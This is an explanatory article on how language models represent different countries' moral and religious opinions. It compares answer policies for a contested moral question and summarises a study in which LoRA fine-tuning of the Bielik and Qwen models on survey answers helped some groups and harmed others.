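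The table applies each policy to the statement "Homosexuality is morally wrong" in two countries, using Pew's 2025 figures. "Accept" includes people who said homosexuality is not a moral issue.

| Policy | South Korea (44% accept, 56% object) | Nigeria (4% accept, 96% object) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard, based on equal rights | Disagree | Disagree |
| Local majority | Agree | Agree |
| Describe the disagreement | Opinion is close to evenly split | Almost everyone objects, though some may hide their views |
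| User's stated values | Depends on the user | Depends on the user |

A model that matches the majority gives the same answer in both countries, which hides that South Koreans are divided and Nigerians are not. Its South Korean answer would also reverse if opinion shifted by seven points. A model that applies a single rights-based standard contradicts most people in both countries, which supporters of that standard would accept to protect a minority. Only a model that describes opinion in each country shows that the question is disputed in South Korea and settled in Nigeria.

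The policies suit different requests, so a developer can combine them. A user who asks what people in Lagos think needs a description of their views. Someone who asks for help in telling their parents needs advice that fits their own values, along with an honest account of the danger. The developer can also use rights to limit what the model will help anyone do to others. The direct question "Is it wrong?" is the hardest to handle, because any verdict takes a side, and a user who wanted guidance may find a description evasive. Matching the majority is the weakest policy for that question, since it picks a side only because more people hold that view.

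### Retraining a model, and what it costs elsewhere

The easiest way for a developer to make a model represent a particular population better is to name the country in the prompt. *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (Czolgowski and Iyasele, 2026) cites research by Tao and colleagues in which this brought later GPT models closer to survey answers for 71% to 81% of countries. It didn't help for the other 19% to 29%, and someone has to name the country each time.

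Czolgowski and Iyasele tested a more lasting remedy, retraining models on survey answers from the groups the models represented worst. They used a World Values Survey question in which people rate the importance of God in their lives from 1 to 10. In China, 52% of respondents answered 1, while 39% of Americans answered 10. They divided respondents from China, Slovakia and the United States into 63 groups by country, sex, age and education. They asked each model to answer 100 times as a member of each group, then measured the Wasserstein distance between its answers and the group's actual answers, on a scale from 0 to 1.

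The Polish model Bielik did worst on five groups of Americans. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% answered 10, but Bielik answered 5 about 90% of the time. The researchers fine-tuned Bielik on the five groups' answers to 236 survey questions that were not about religion. They used LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional numbers called an adapter. Training took under 15 minutes on one chip.

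Bielik moved closer to all five groups, with its distance from them falling by 16.8% on average. But its distance from the Chinese groups rose by 50.2% on average, and it moved further from 20 of the 23. The largest increase was 251%, for elderly Chinese men with little education. The table shows the average distance for each country, with the figures after training calculated from the reported changes.

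| Country | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| China | 0.173 | 0.250 |
| Slovakia | 0.249 | 0.217 |
| United States | 0.288 | 0.277 |

After training, the country averages were closer together, but mainly because China's got worse. Americans as a whole gained very little, since half of the American groups outside the training data also got worse. Over all 63 groups, the average distance from the model rose slightly, from about 0.232 to 0.245, and the largest distance for any group rose from 0.365 to 0.439. The five worst-served groups were all American before training and all made up of Chinese people aged 50 or over afterwards.

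The same method had the opposite effect on Qwen, a smaller Chinese model that did worst on five groups of Chinese men. After training on those groups' answers, the average distance between its answers and theirs rose by 13.9%. Its answers also moved further from those of the other Chinese groups and closer to those of Americans. Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen may be too small to learn from this training, or that its earlier fine-tuning may have counteracted it.

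They interpret Bielik's improvement as cultural knowledge carried over from other subjects to religion. A simpler explanation is that the model just learned to give higher numbers. That would explain why it moved closer to religious Americans and Slovaks and further from secular Chinese people. Qwen's answers for its target groups also moved up the scale, although it was trained on Chinese answers. With one question, three countries and two retrained models, the study can't rule out this simpler explanation.

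Another weakness of the training data was that it included only the group's most common answer to each question. If 51% of a group answered one way and 49% another, the data left out the answer given by the 49%. Training on this data could bring the model's answers closer to those of a typical member of the group, but also teach it to ignore the group's minority views.

Other corrections have also overshot. Czolgowski and Iyasele cite a study by An and colleagues in which newer models assessing résumés favoured groups that earlier models had treated unfairly. Developers therefore need to test how any retraining affects groups it was not meant to help. In Bielik's case, the average change across the 58 groups outside the training data was not statistically significant, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed the damage to the Chinese groups.

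Keeping the corrections separate is one way to limit such damage. OpinionGPT, an earlier project that Czolgowski and Iyasele describe, trained 11 adapters for different geographic, political, gender and age perspectives, and let users choose between them. With this design, an American adapter would not change the answers for Chinese users. But the user would have to choose a perspective, or the developer would have to guess it. Each adapter could also make one version of a group's opinion the standard one.
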